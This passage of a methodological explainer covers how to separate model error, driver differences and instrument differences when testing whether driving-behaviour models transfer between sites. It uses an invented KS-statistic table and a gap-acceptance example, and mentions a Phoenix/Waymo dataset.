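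In these lists of numbers, the German motorway recordings are close to one another, while the two Californian ones are close to a Chinese set. The Chinese and Californian recordings all cover congested traffic, so congestion may shape recorded driving more than nationality does. But all the transfer scores in the study are displacement errors for the closest of six predicted paths, so they do not show whether a model's acceptance curve or near-miss rate carries over from one place to another.

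### Separating the model, the site and the instrument

Identifying the cause of a difference in a transfer test requires a few additional comparisons. In this invented example, cars with sensors record site A and a helicopter records site B. The helicopter also films site A while the cars are recording it. Researchers train a model on half of the cars' recordings from site A and compare the gaps that drivers accept, with 2,000 gaps in each sample. The table gives the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic under three possible causes.

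| Comparison | The model is wrong | Drivers at B differ | The instruments differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at A (cars), one half against the other | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| People at A (cars) against people at A (helicopter) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| People at A (cars) against people at B (helicopter) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Model against people at A (cars), unused half | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Model against people at B (helicopter) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

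The first row is the noise floor. Two random samples of 2,000 independent gaps from the same drivers differ by about 0.03. The researchers should split the data by day or by drive, because gaps from the same queue are alike, and putting them in both halves makes the noise floor too low.

The last row is an ordinary transfer test, which gives the same result whatever the cause. A fault in the model shows up in the fourth row. Only the second row can separate the effect of the site from that of the instrument, and it requires two instruments to record the same traffic at the same time.

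Several causes usually act together, so a measure that shows the direction of a difference is more useful than the KS statistic. Suppose the critical gap at site A is 5.0 seconds in the cars' recordings and 4.8 seconds in the helicopter's, and the critical gap at site B is 4.5 seconds. Then 0.2 seconds of the half-second difference between the sites comes from the instruments and 0.3 seconds from the drivers. A faulty model with a critical gap of 4.5 seconds would match site B exactly and appear to transfer perfectly, although its critical gap is half a second too short for the drivers it learned from.

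The Phoenix study contains a version of the first and third rows, but most of its tests use automated cars instead of people. It has no equivalent of the second row because the helicopter did not film the drives that Waymo published. Zhang and colleagues ask for releases that combine raw sensor data with outside measurements of the same place and time. If Waymo published its own tracks for a few hours of driving that a helicopter also filmed, researchers could measure directly how much Waymo's smoothing reduces the recorded deceleration in a hard stop.
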